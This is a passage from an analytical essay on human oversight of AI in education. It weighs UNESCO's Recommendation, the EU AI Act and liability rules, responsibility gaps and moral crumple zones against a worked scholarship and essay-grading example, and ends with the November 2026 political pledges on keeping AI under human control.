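Insisting on the committee's choices means 30 fewer graduations. Nobody can identify the applicants who lose out, but they have the same worth as she does, so an argument from dignity applies to them too. Her objection therefore has to be that nobody considered the fact that makes her case unusual, not simply that the model is a machine.

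High accuracy overall does not answer that objection, because it can hide the errors that matter most, as with a program that rejects every scholarship applicant. Kieser and colleagues illustrate this with an invented early-warning system that is right about 93% of 1,000 students but finds only 30 of the 50 who go on to fail. They call this only slightly better than tossing a coin, but that understates the system's performance. A coin would also give false warnings to about 475 of the 950 students who pass, while the system gives them to 50.

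They recommend that AI systems generally avoid high-impact decisions when they are very uncertain, and that a teacher look more closely at uncertain predictions. For the university, that would mean sending borderline applications to a person, which would catch many errors. It might well miss hers, because a model that has no information about her father can be wrong even when its confidence is high. In a famous example from the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl pointed out that a formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. However, experts who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many such exceptions.

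The university could let the model rank everyone and give a person the final say only on borderline applications and on applicants who report special circumstances. This would meet most of the argument from dignity, because a human decision adds little respect and some error for an applicant with nothing unusual to report. The arrangement would not satisfy paragraph 26, because the model alone would still refuse thousands of people, with effects that are hard to reverse. The Recommendation therefore goes further than the argument from dignity can justify. A supporter of the Recommendation could reply that nobody knows in advance who has special circumstances, and that most applicants will report some if doing so guarantees a human reader.

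### Rare diseases

The student framework accepts some machine agency, in which a system acts without a person directing each step, for tasks such as diagnosing rare diseases. This seems inconsistent with its rule on high-stakes decisions, since a missed diagnosis can kill. The practical argument for it is that a family doctor may never have seen a patient with a particular rare disease, while a model can compare the symptoms with thousands of published cases.

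The argument from dignity helps explain why using AI to suggest a diagnosis is less troubling than automating scholarship decisions. Whether a patient has a disease is a question of fact, and the patient's reasons do not change the answer. Doctors can often check the suggestion with a further test, even if they would never have thought of the disease themselves, but no such test exists for a refused scholarship. The choice of treatment does depend on the patient's reasons. One patient may accept a dangerous operation for a chance of a cure and another may not, and whoever decides has to understand why.

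A hospital can still follow the Recommendation's rule on diagnosis if the model proposes the disease and a doctor orders the test and confirms the result. That seems a reasonable reading of "some machine agency". But high stakes alone do not explain why a machine may do more here than in a scholarship office. It also matters whether anyone can check the machine's answer, and whether the decision depends on reasons that only the affected person can give.

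## Human accountability: who answers for an AI-assisted decision

Responsibility, accountability and liability mean different things, and a person or company can have one without the others. For example, an official can be answerable for a decision a machine made, and can also escape answering for a decision they made themselves. Writers on AI use the three terms almost interchangeably, and the Recommendation often does too.

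### Three senses of responsibility

Moral responsibility is about whether someone deserves blame for what happened. On most accounts, that depends on what the person knew and whether they could have acted differently. Moral responsibility does not require an institution, so a teacher who grades carelessly is to blame even if nobody finds out.

The Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens gave the standard definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional body. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Much of what organisations call accountability does not meet this definition. A university that publishes a yearly report on its scholarship model is transparent,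 but it is accountable only if someone can question it about the report and impose consequences for a bad answer.

Legal liability is a duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty. It does not always require blame. Under strict liability, for example, a manufacturer pays for the harm that a defective product causes, however careful the manufacturer was.

The aftermath of England's A-level grades in 2020 shows how accountability can be met in one sense but not in others. Within ten days of the government's reversal, the head of Ofqual had resigned and the prime minister had decided to replace the education department's most senior civil servant. In September a parliamentary committee questioned Ofqual's leaders in public. So there was a forum, and some people faced consequences. But the education secretary, who had told Ofqual to keep the grade distribution steady, stayed in office for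 another year. If that objective was the larger fault, the consequences did not match the moral responsibility. A resignation also does not compensate a student who has lost a university place.

### What paragraphs 35, 42 and 68 require

Paragraph 35 of UNESCO's Recommendation asks member states to ensure that people can always trace "ethical and legal responsibility" for each stage of an AI system's life cycle to a person or an existing legal entity. This requires only that someone can be identified, so a state could comply without anyone ever having to answer questions or face consequences for a mistake. The same paragraph extends oversight to the public.

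Paragraph 42 applies to decisions based "in any way" on an AI system, so it covers AI-assisted decisions. It assigns ethical responsibility and liability to AI actors "corresponding to their role". The Recommendation counts end-users as AI actors, so a teacher who uses a grading tool shares responsibility with the company that built it.

The paragraph doesn't explain how to divide that responsibility. If "role" means a formal position, the person who signs the decision carries most of the responsibility. If "role" means actual influence on the result, the developer may carry more. The second reading is better, because an organisation can write a job description that makes a junior employee formally responsible for almost anything.

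Paragraph 68 asks states to introduce or clarify liability rules where necessary. It says that ultimate responsibility and accountability must lie with natural or legal persons, and that AI systems should not have legal personality. In 2017, by contrast, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. The obvious objection is that a robot owns nothing unless someone gives it money or insurance, so a victim who won a case could still receive no compensation.

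Air Canada tried a similar defence without any such law. The chatbot on its website had wrongly told a passenger that they could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, and the airline denied liability for what the chatbot had said. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

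Denying legal personality to AI prevents people from shifting responsibility to the system, but they can still shift it to a company, which is also a legal person. Paragraph 36 refers to "ultimate human responsibility", but paragraph 68 allows responsibility to end with a company, which may have no assets and whose staff may all have left.

None of the three paragraphs sets up a forum in Bovens's sense. Paragraph 43 comes closer, with audits, impact assessments and protection for whistle-blowers, and under paragraph 55 states should investigate harms and enforce remedies. These measures would give a forum information and powers, but each state still has to decide who questions whom.

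### Accountability in the two frameworks

The student framework introduces human accountability at the second of its three levels. It teaches that accountability is a legal obligation of the people who create AI systems and the companies that provide AI services. This is narrower than paragraph 42 of the Recommendation, which covers every AI actor. The framework also presents the obligation as existing law, while the Recommendation only says what states should do.

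The teacher framework also places human accountability at its second level. Teachers remain accountable for pedagogical decisions made with the help of an AI tool, such as what grade an essay deserves, but only after public authorities have validated the tools and trained the teachers. Fengchun Miao, who led the drafting of the student framework, makes a similar point in slides for a 2026 keynote, listing training and support as a precondition for effective AI in education and calling for adjusting teachers' duties as well as upholding their rights.

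The condition is fair to teachers, who rarely choose the software and cannot test it on thousands of essays. But it could leave nobody accountable. If a ministry never validates a tool, the teacher has an excuse, and the ministry may say it took no part in the grading. The condition makes sense only if accountability passes to whoever failed to meet it, so that the ministry answers for grades given with a tool it should have checked. The condition also should not excuse a teacher who pastes essays into a chatbot the school has told staff not to use.

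### Whether the law holds creators and providers to account

The student framework's claim is easiest to test in the European Union, which has gone further than most places in writing such duties into law. The AI Act puts legal obligations on providers, although those for high-risk systems start only in December 2027. Regulators enforce most of these obligations. If a provider trains a grading tool on poor data, an authority can fine the provider, but the Act gives the student who got the wrong grade no right to compensation. The Act also puts duties on deployers, which the framework's claim leaves out. Bauer explains that a deployer must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority to do it.

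In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims claim compensation. According to the European Parliament's page tracking the proposal, *AI liability directive*, it would have created a rebuttable "presumption of causality". Once a claimant had shown certain things, including the defendant's fault, a court would have presumed that the fault led to the AI system's output unless the defendant disproved it. The directive would also have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

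*Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement followed a summit in Paris at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI, but the article notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. In May a committee of the Parliament called the law premature and unnecessary, and the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October.

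The directive would have done little for AI-assisted decisions in any case. The draft excluded cases where an AI system only gave advice and a person assessed the matter and acted, on the theory that victims could trace such harm to a human in the ordinary way. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that this exclusion gave organisations an incentive to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without saying more about what the human did.

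The EU adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive. It makes software a product and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, who is strictly liable for defects. Courts can order defendants to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. These cases include a defendant's failure to disclose evidence, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

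The strength of these rules depends on the kind of harm. Suppose hospital software miscalculates a dose and a nurse gives it without noticing. The injured patient can claim from the provider without proving that anyone was careless, and the provider cannot reduce its liability by pointing out that the nurse should have caught the mistake. But the directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely economic loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. A student who loses a university place because of a wrong grade therefore cannot claim under it, and neither can an applicant whom the scholarship model rejected because of where they went to school.

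A student with a medically recognised psychological injury would have a slightly better case, but would still have to show that the grading tool lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A low mark is hard to describe as a safety defect.

The directive applies only to products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. By June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its legislation, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had still not published a draft by 4 December. The United Kingdom is further behind. Its Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation on a similar change in October.

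Most of the harm that AI-assisted decisions do to people's prospects therefore falls under national law and the GDPR, which lets people claim compensation from an organisation that has harmed them by breaching data protection rules. Micallef Grimaud (2026) writes in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that it takes complex, case-by-case analysis to prove that an AI system malfunctioned and to establish who should answer for it. The student framework's claim works better as a statement of what the law ought to be than as a description of the law, because it is about half right in the EU and wrong in countries that have no comparable statutes.

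### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think there is a deeper obstacle than missing laws. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines which learn can cause harm for which no one is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
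2. A learning machine acts on rules that it has acquired from data or experience, and neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control them.
3. So neither the maker nor the operator is responsible for some of the harm it causes.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for that harm, and society must either do without such machines or accept the gap.

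The premise about control matches how people usually assign blame. They don't blame a driver whose brakes fail without warning a week after a proper inspection. But people do accept responsibility for risks whose exact results they cannot foresee. A driver who sets off with worn brakes does not know whether the car will hit anyone, but is still to blame if it does.

That weakens the step from the second premise to the third. A vendor cannot predict which essays its tool will misjudge, but it can estimate how many by testing the tool on essays that experienced examiners have already marked. If the tool gets 3% badly wrong, the vendor can expect about 600 bad grades in 20,000. Matthias was most concerned with machines that keep learning while in use, whose error rates can change after the tests. A model that stays fixed after training, like the one in the scholarship office, leaves a smaller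 responsibility gap. A company that lets its model keep learning has chosen to make it harder to predict.

Someone who accepts Matthias's argument can answer that this only makes the vendor responsible for taking the risk. If the vendor tested thoroughly, published the error rate and sold the tool only where it did better than human markers, it may have done nothing wrong, and the student who got the bad grade would still have nobody to blame. That seems right, but it is also true of many accidents that don't involve AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks defenders of the responsibility gap to explain exactly when it occurs and why it should worry people. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technologies, so they do not create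 a gap.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (people's awareness of their duty to prevent harm). Some of these gaps have causes other than machine learning. For example, a ministry that keeps its vendor contract secret creates a gap in public accountability even if the software is a simple formula. That gap is much easier to close than the one Matthias described, because the ministry can publish the contract.

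Liability law can avoid most of the argument, since strict liability does not require control or foresight. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective, so learning is not in itself an excuse for the manufacturer. However, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. This defence could reopen Matthias's gap for the least predictable systems. Member states may remove the defence for specific types of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

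Paragraph 42 of the Recommendation says that ethical responsibility and liability should "always" be attributable to someone. States can ensure this for liability by passing a law that specifies who pays, but they cannot make someone blameworthy by law. If everyone involved took proper care, a rule that someone must always be morally responsible will lead to blaming a person who did nothing wrong.

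### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the person working most closely with it is the most likely to become the scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technological system and the organisation behind it.

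One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little practice. Much of the public discussion was about the serious mistakes they then made. Elish asks how far the automation contributed to these mistakes, since pilots who seldom fly by hand lose the skill.

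An operator in a crumple zone can still deserve some blame. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. American crash investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The criminal charges, brought only against the driver, left out much of what the investigators had found.

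The pattern also occurs in offices, and without AI. British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices, of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on the Post Office's Horizon accounting software. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing. The sub-postmasters had to make up the apparent losses but could not look inside the system to see where the figures came from.

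Requiring human approval can create the same arrangement. Wilson and colleagues quote the legal and technology scholar Ben Green, who warned in 2022 that human oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. A reviewer's signature can make this worse, because it may take the decision outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions while letting everyone else blame the reviewer.

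Elish's idea is easy to abuse, because any careless official can claim that the software left them no choice. Comparing the blame an official receives with what they could have done helps prevent this. An official who had the time, information and authority to correct a decision can fairly be asked why they didn't.

### A wrong grade, from developer to teacher

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose language model and a vendor builds an essay-grading tool on it. In the vendor's tests, the tool's marks differ from those of experienced examiners by 2.5 points out of 100 on ordinary essays and by 12.5 points on the one essay in twenty with an unusual argument. The average difference is 3 points. The education ministry approves the tool because of that average, and a school buys it.

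A teacher has 120 final essays to grade. Reading each one properly takes fifteen minutes, or thirty hours in all, but the school allows six hours because its AI grading tool is supposed to save time. One student's original essay deserves 68. The tool suggests 54, the teacher confirms the mark after three minutes, and the student misses the grade needed for university.

Under the EU's AI Act, the tool would be high-risk because it evaluates learning outcomes. The vendor would be its provider and the school its deployer. The model's developer has had separate duties since August 2025, including giving companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its limits. The ministry has no special duty under the Act just because it approved the tool, although the teacher framework's condition depends on the ministry doing that job well. The table includes both legal duties and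 duties that follow from the argument so far.

| Party | Duty | What it must be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tell the vendor what the model does badly and when a new version changes its behaviour | The documentation it supplied, with dates and version numbers |
| Vendor | Test the tool for grading and disclose where it fails | Results for different kinds of essay as well as the average, and a log of the suggested mark |
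| Ministry | Validate the tool before schools use it and arrange training | Who tested it, on which students' work, and why the errors were acceptable |
| School | Give the work to trained staff with enough time and the authority to disagree | Training records, hours allowed per essay, and how it handled teachers' complaints about the tool |
| Teacher | Judge the essay and report suspected faults | A reason for the mark that refers to the essay and the marking criteria |

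The teacher cannot give such a reason because three minutes was not enough time to form one. Most of the responsibility for this failure belongs to the school, which set the workload, and to the ministry, which accepted an average that hid the problem. If the vendor never gave the ministry separate figures for unusual essays, the vendor is the most responsible.

The teacher could still have told the school that thirty hours of reading would not fit into six, or recorded that they had confirmed the marks without reading the essays in full. Such a record would make it much harder for the school to blame them later. But a teacher on a temporary contract might reasonably be afraid to write it, which is why whistle-blower protection belongs in paragraph 43.

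If the school had allowed thirty hours and the teacher had clicked "confirm" while watching television, the teacher would deserve most of the blame. The vendor would still have to answer for the tool's weakness with unusual essays, because one party's carelessness does not excuse another's.

Compensation is different because the student should receive it only once. If national law allows a claim, the simplest arrangement is for the school or its public authority to pay the student and then recover what it can from the vendor. The student knows which school gave the grade but may never have heard of the vendor or the developer. Many legal systems already make employers pay for their employees' negligence at work, and in 2000 Britain's highest court accepted that this could apply to education staff. Whether the school gets its money back would depend largely on its contract with the vendor,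 so it should negotiate repayment terms before buying the tool.

A real case in Massachusetts went better. In 2025, NBC10 Boston reported that AI scoring had given wrong marks to about 1,400 essays in the state's school tests. A teacher in Lowell noticed the problem while reading students' essays alongside their preliminary scores. The district reported it to the state, and the contractor, Cognia, rescored the essays. The teacher could see both the work and the score, had time to read them before the results became final, and could report the fault to people with the power to correct it.

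## Human control over data, training and deployment

It is fair to make people answer for a decision only if they had some control over it, and people exercise much of that control before anyone reviews a case. In block 4.2.1 of the student framework, on human accountability, students learn that the people who create an AI system must keep human control over collecting and processing data, training the model, designing functions and interfaces, deploying the system, and monitoring it and acting on feedback.

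The framework also distinguishes three levels of control. At the regulatory level, governments make rules, such as a legal standard for training data. At the institutional level, a university or company decides which systems to build or buy and who may use them. At the individual level, a teacher or student decides whether to use a tool and what information to give it. The teacher framework adds practical measures, including asking for consent before collecting people's data and labelling it in a way that reduces bias.

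A scholarship applicant has control only at the individual level, where it has the least effect. She can leave a box on the form empty, but she cannot choose what the model learns to predict. The table lists the main choices for the scholarship. Records of who made each choice matter because an organisation that lacks them may simply have accepted the software's default settings.

| Stage | Choices | Who can make them | Record that would prove it |
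|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Which years and applicants to include, and what to delete | The university, which holds the old applications | A dated description of the data, with the size of each group before and after cleaning |
| Training | What the model learns to predict | Whoever builds the model, usually the provider | The reasons for the choice and the results of the alternatives |
| Functions and interfaces | Whether the system ranks or recommends, and what staff and applicants see | The provider, and the university where the settings allow | A specification and dated screenshots |
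| Deployment | Whether to use the model, for whom, and when to stop | The university's managers | A signed approval for one version and one purpose, and logs |
| Monitoring | What to measure, and what result calls for action | The provider and the university | Yearly results for each group, and what people changed because of them |

### Data collection and processing

Suppose the university trains its model on one year of past applications, 8,000 from cities and 2,000 from rural areas. Developers usually "clean" data first, which often means deleting incomplete records. If 5% of the urban applications and 30% of the rural ones are incomplete, perhaps because small schools don't offer every course on the form, deleting these leaves 7,600 urban applications and 1,400 rural ones. The rural share falls from 20% to under 16%, although nobody intended to exclude anyone.

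In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document explaining how its makers collected it, what it contains and what it is suitable for. A datasheet for the scholarship data would show the drop in rural applications, so a reader could ask about it.

EU law similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to have suitable practices for data collection, cleaning and labelling, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026. These practices must cover the origin of the data, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, and gaps that prevent compliance. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The summary at the top of the page omits "as far as possible", which makes the duty look stricter than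 it is.

In paragraph 71 of its Recommendation, UNESCO asks states to develop strategies that ensure the "continual evaluation" of training data, including whether the methods of collecting and selecting it were adequate. In paragraph 76, it encourages standards for labelling datasets and breaking them down by gender and other characteristics.

Labelling means attaching to each example the answer that the model should learn. In the scholarship data, the labels are the committee's past decisions. To reduce bias in them, the university could ask new readers to judge a sample of old applications without seeing the applicant's address or school. At ten minutes each, 1,000 applications would take about 170 hours.

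Consent gives applicants less control than it seems to. An applicant who must tick a box to be considered for a scholarship is hardly free to refuse. If the university lets people refuse without penalty, and rural applicants refuse more often, the data becomes less representative. Paragraph 73 of the Recommendation also gives people the ability to access and erase their personal data in AI systems, with some exceptions. The university can easily delete an old application from its files, but the application has already slightly influenced the numbers inside the model. The surest way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the application.

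Under paragraph 74, states should ensure full security for sensitive data, such as health records and data on ethnic origin. A university can avoid leaking data on ethnic origin by never collecting it, but then it cannot easily check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently. Article 4a of the AI Act, added by the 2026 amendment, lets providers use such data to find and correct bias if they follow certain safeguards.

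### Model training

Developers call the answer a model is trained to predict its target, and whoever chooses the target decides what the model is for. For a scholarship office, the obvious target is the committee's past decision, because it is already in the files.

Suppose past committees gave awards to 12% of the 8,000 urban applicants and 2% of the 2,000 rural ones. If this year's applicants are similar, a model that copies those rates recommends

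0.12 × 8,000 = 960 urban awards and 0.02 × 2,000 = 40 rural awards.

Suppose the developers choose another target, such as how well students did at university compared with others from similar schools, and the new model recommends 10% of each group. The awards become 800 and 200. This change in target moves 160 awards before any reviewer opens a file. If the university had kept the old model and its reviewers had changed 20 awards, all in favour of rural applicants, they would have moved only an eighth as many.

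The calculation does not show that 800 and 200 is the fairer result. The rural applicants may have been weaker on average, or the committee may have undervalued them, and the award figures would look the same either way. Giving each group the same success rate is also a policy that someone has to defend. The university, not a software engineer, has the authority to choose, but the engineer will choose by default if nobody tells the university that there is a choice.

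The alternative target also has practical problems. Degree results take years to arrive, and the university mostly has them for students it funded, since many applicants it refused never enrolled. It has far less evidence about rural students, because only 40 win funding each year, compared with 960 urban students.

The same shortage affects testing. If the developers set aside a random tenth of the old applications to test a model that copies past decisions, the test set will contain about 96 urban awards and 4 rural ones. A model that missed all four rural awards and got everything else right would still be 99.6% accurate.

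Article 10 of the AI Act requires a provider's data practices to cover its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", but it does not require the provider to choose a good target. For the scholarship model, the assumption would be that a past award measures merit, and an inspector could ask for the evidence. The old decisions could still meet the article's main quality requirements, because they are relevant, include urban and rural applicants in the right proportions, and accurately record what the committee did.

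Providers must also look for bias that is likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The EU's anti-discrimination directives do not list living in the countryside, so a provider might argue that it does not have to look for the gap between 12% and 2%. A rural applicant could reply that education is a fundamental right in EU law.

Paragraphs 71 to 74 of the Recommendation do not mention the choice of target. Paragraph 66 is more useful, since under it states should ensure that training data do not foster economic or social inequalities. Paragraph 28 covers equity between rural and urban areas in access to AI systems and participation in their life cycle, which does not obviously include winning a scholarship.

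### Functions and interfaces

The same model can produce different awards depending on what the software does with its scores. In an extreme case, a model uses only where applicants live, and estimates a 12% chance of an award for every urban applicant and 2% for every rural one. If the software picks the 1,000 highest scores, every award goes to an urban applicant. A real model also uses marks and other entries, so its results would be less extreme, but ranking can still widen the gap in past decisions and leave rural applicants with fewer than 40 of the 1,000 awards.

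The application form is also an interface, though the person who designed it may never have thought of it as part of an AI system. It gave the applicant who nursed her dying father nowhere to mention this. For staff, the design of the screen determines whether they see the model's answer before they read the application, and whether overriding it takes more clicks than confirming it. A university has the best chance of changing the form and the screen before it signs the contract. Dated screenshots would later show what people saw, which is hard to reconstruct after a software update.

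Paragraph 72 of the Recommendation's data policy encourages privacy by design, or building privacy into a system from the start, but the policy does not ask designers to make disagreement easy. The AI Act covers interfaces mainly in its article on human oversight. Article 12 also affects design because it requires providers to build logging into the system.

### Deployment

Deployment starts with deciding whether to use AI. Under paragraph 57 of the Recommendation, public authorities should assess this openly before they consider which method to use. The university's managers could begin with a trial in which the model scores last year's applications and the scores affect nobody.

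They also need to be able to stop using the model. Ten people would need more than four weeks of full-time work to read 10,000 applications. If a university has let its readers go because the model was supposed to save their time, it could not in practice switch the model off two weeks before the awards are due. A plan for stopping therefore has to name the people who would read the applications.

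Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these logs should help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider to monitor it after release, and help the deployer to monitor its operation. The Act lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places, but not for education systems, so the university should write its own list into the contract.

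*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a full record as a "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from the source data through the model's inference and recommendation to the decision, its effect and the feedback. For one scholarship application, the chain would include the model's version, the entries it used, its recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the time of each step. If one version turned out to be faulty, an investigator could find every application it had scored. Without version numbers, the investigator might have to recheck all 10,000 applications.

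Deployers generally have to keep logs for at least six months. That may be too short for a student who discovers an error in her second year, but keeping logs longer leaves more sensitive data that could be stolen. A log can show that a reviewer confirmed a refusal, but the person who chose the training target will be named only in the approval documents, if at all.

### Monitoring and feedback

If the university retrains its model every year on the latest awards, and those awards mostly follow the model's recommendations, the model learns from its own output. The split of 960 and 40 then looks like a confirmed pattern. Article 10 addresses this by requiring providers to look for bias "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

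Someone has to decide in advance what would count as a warning. If each rural applicant has a 10% chance of an award, the rural total will usually fall between about 173 and 227 by chance alone. A year with 160 rural awards should therefore lead to an investigation. Without a written threshold, managers can very easily put a bad year down to chance.

The university cannot tell from award totals whether its refusals were right, because many of the people it refuses never study there. It could learn more by giving 50 of its 1,000 awards to randomly chosen applicants just below the cut-off and following their results. But 50 applicants with slightly better scores would lose their awards, and only someone with authority over the scholarships should approve that.

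Paragraph 71 of the Recommendation calls for feedback mechanisms that let AI actors learn from mistakes and share good practice. Article 72 of the AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty of the provider. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan*, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and some of the data may come from deployers. A vendor that supplies fifty universities might recognise a fault that a single university would attribute to chance, but only if the universities send in their results.

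The provider must also have a monitoring plan. According to *Article 72*, a question-and-answer guide, the Commission will adopt guidance on the plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Providers of educational systems will then have three months before their duties begin.

The European Commission's *Recital 155* explains that monitoring matters even more for systems that keep learning after release. It also excludes the sensitive operational data of police and other law enforcement authorities from monitoring, so providers may know least about how their systems perform in a field where an error can deprive someone of their liberty.

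### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers of technology, set out two conditions for control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), thinking mainly of weapons and self-driving cars. On their account, operating a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for having meaningful control over it.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. "System" here includes the staff and procedures around the software. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to know that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

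The university can test for tracking. If the scholarships are meant to fund promising students wherever they live, changing an applicant's address from a city to a village should not change the result, but the information that she nursed her dying father should be able to change it. The model that copies past awards fails the second test and, if it uses the address, probably the first as well. The arrangement as a whole could still pass the second test if a member of staff read every statement of special circumstances.

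Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent. The vendor's engineer understands the model but has never thought about rural applicants. The chair of the scholarship committee expects to be blamed if a newspaper finds out about the 40 awards, but has never heard of a training target. The condition requires one person to have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, and neither of them has both. The university could meet it by having the engineer explain the target to the chair and show the chair the figures of 960 and 40 before the chair approves the model.

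The tracking condition is less helpful when people disagree about which reasons a system should respond to. England's 2020 grading formula responded very well to ministers' wish to keep the grade distribution steady and hardly at all to the quality of a student's work, so whether it met the condition depends on whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for moral reasons, which excludes some bad ones, such as favouring families who might donate to the university. But reasonable people disagree about what scholarships are for, and the condition does not resolve that disagreement.

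### Whether AI is "human-led"

The first level of the student framework teaches that AI is "human-led" and that its creators' decisions influence how it affects people. This is a good answer to a politician who blames a "mutant algorithm". But the people who use a system often cannot control it, and a student might wrongly conclude from this lesson that they can.

A school might buy access to a general-purpose language model and use it to comment on essays. The developer collected the data and trained the model before the school became a customer. The school chooses the tasks, the instructions it gives the model, which students use it and when to stop using it. The school therefore controls deployment, its own monitoring and a little of the interface.

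The developer can also replace the model with a new version without the school's agreement. The school could run 100 essays that its teachers have already marked through every new version, which would reveal a change in the model's standards but not the cause. Alternatively, it could use a model that anyone can download, and keep the same version for as long as it likes. It would then need staff who can run the model, and would still have had no say in the original training.

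A ministry that buys for thousands of schools can demand more than a single school can, such as notice of updates or test results for each group of students. Control over the early stages depends heavily on bargaining power, so a single school has the most to gain from regulatory control.

Developers do not have complete control either. As Matthias argued in his paper on the responsibility gap, the maker of a learning machine cannot fully predict what it will do. A developer can still restrict a model after discovering unwanted behaviour, but only if someone is monitoring it. Designers can also partly make up for unpredictable training by limiting what a system can do. The scholarship model, for example, can behave unexpectedly in far fewer ways because it can only answer yes or no.

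The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports a bleaker assessment from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. In a letter to the prime minister, the institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. It also described an accelerating trend of AI companies using AI to build their next models. If AI writes the training code and labels the data, people make fewer of the choices that block 4.2.1 assigns to them. "Human-led" is therefore becoming a less accurate description of AI, but it is still reasonable to demand human leadership from the companies that build it.

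### The political pledges of November 2026

Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited the institute's letter when he told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that nations should agree humans must always keep control over AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails" for such an agreement. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The other three cover openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI beneficial and away from people who would misuse it.

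*UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Burnham wants human control "at every level" of AI development. Britain will chair the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027 and wants the group to sign a "Manchester Compact" that November. The United States is a G20 member, but President Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the same report.

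The first guardrail resembles the monitoring stage in the student framework, but Burnham is concerned that AI might improve itself until nobody can oversee it. The scholarship model poses no such danger, so every G20 country could comply fully with the compact while a university went on giving 40 awards to rural applicants. "Human control" in this sense also does not specify which humans have control or what they do with it. A government that used AI to score its citizens' behaviour would have the system under human control, although paragraph 26 of the Recommendation rules out social scoring.

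The United States and China made a narrower promise, at least by the American account. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person's involvement. The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

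Bessent's version is closer to human determination than to human control. An officer could approve an attack, or a committee chair a list of scholarships, without knowing anything about the data or training behind the system that proposed it.

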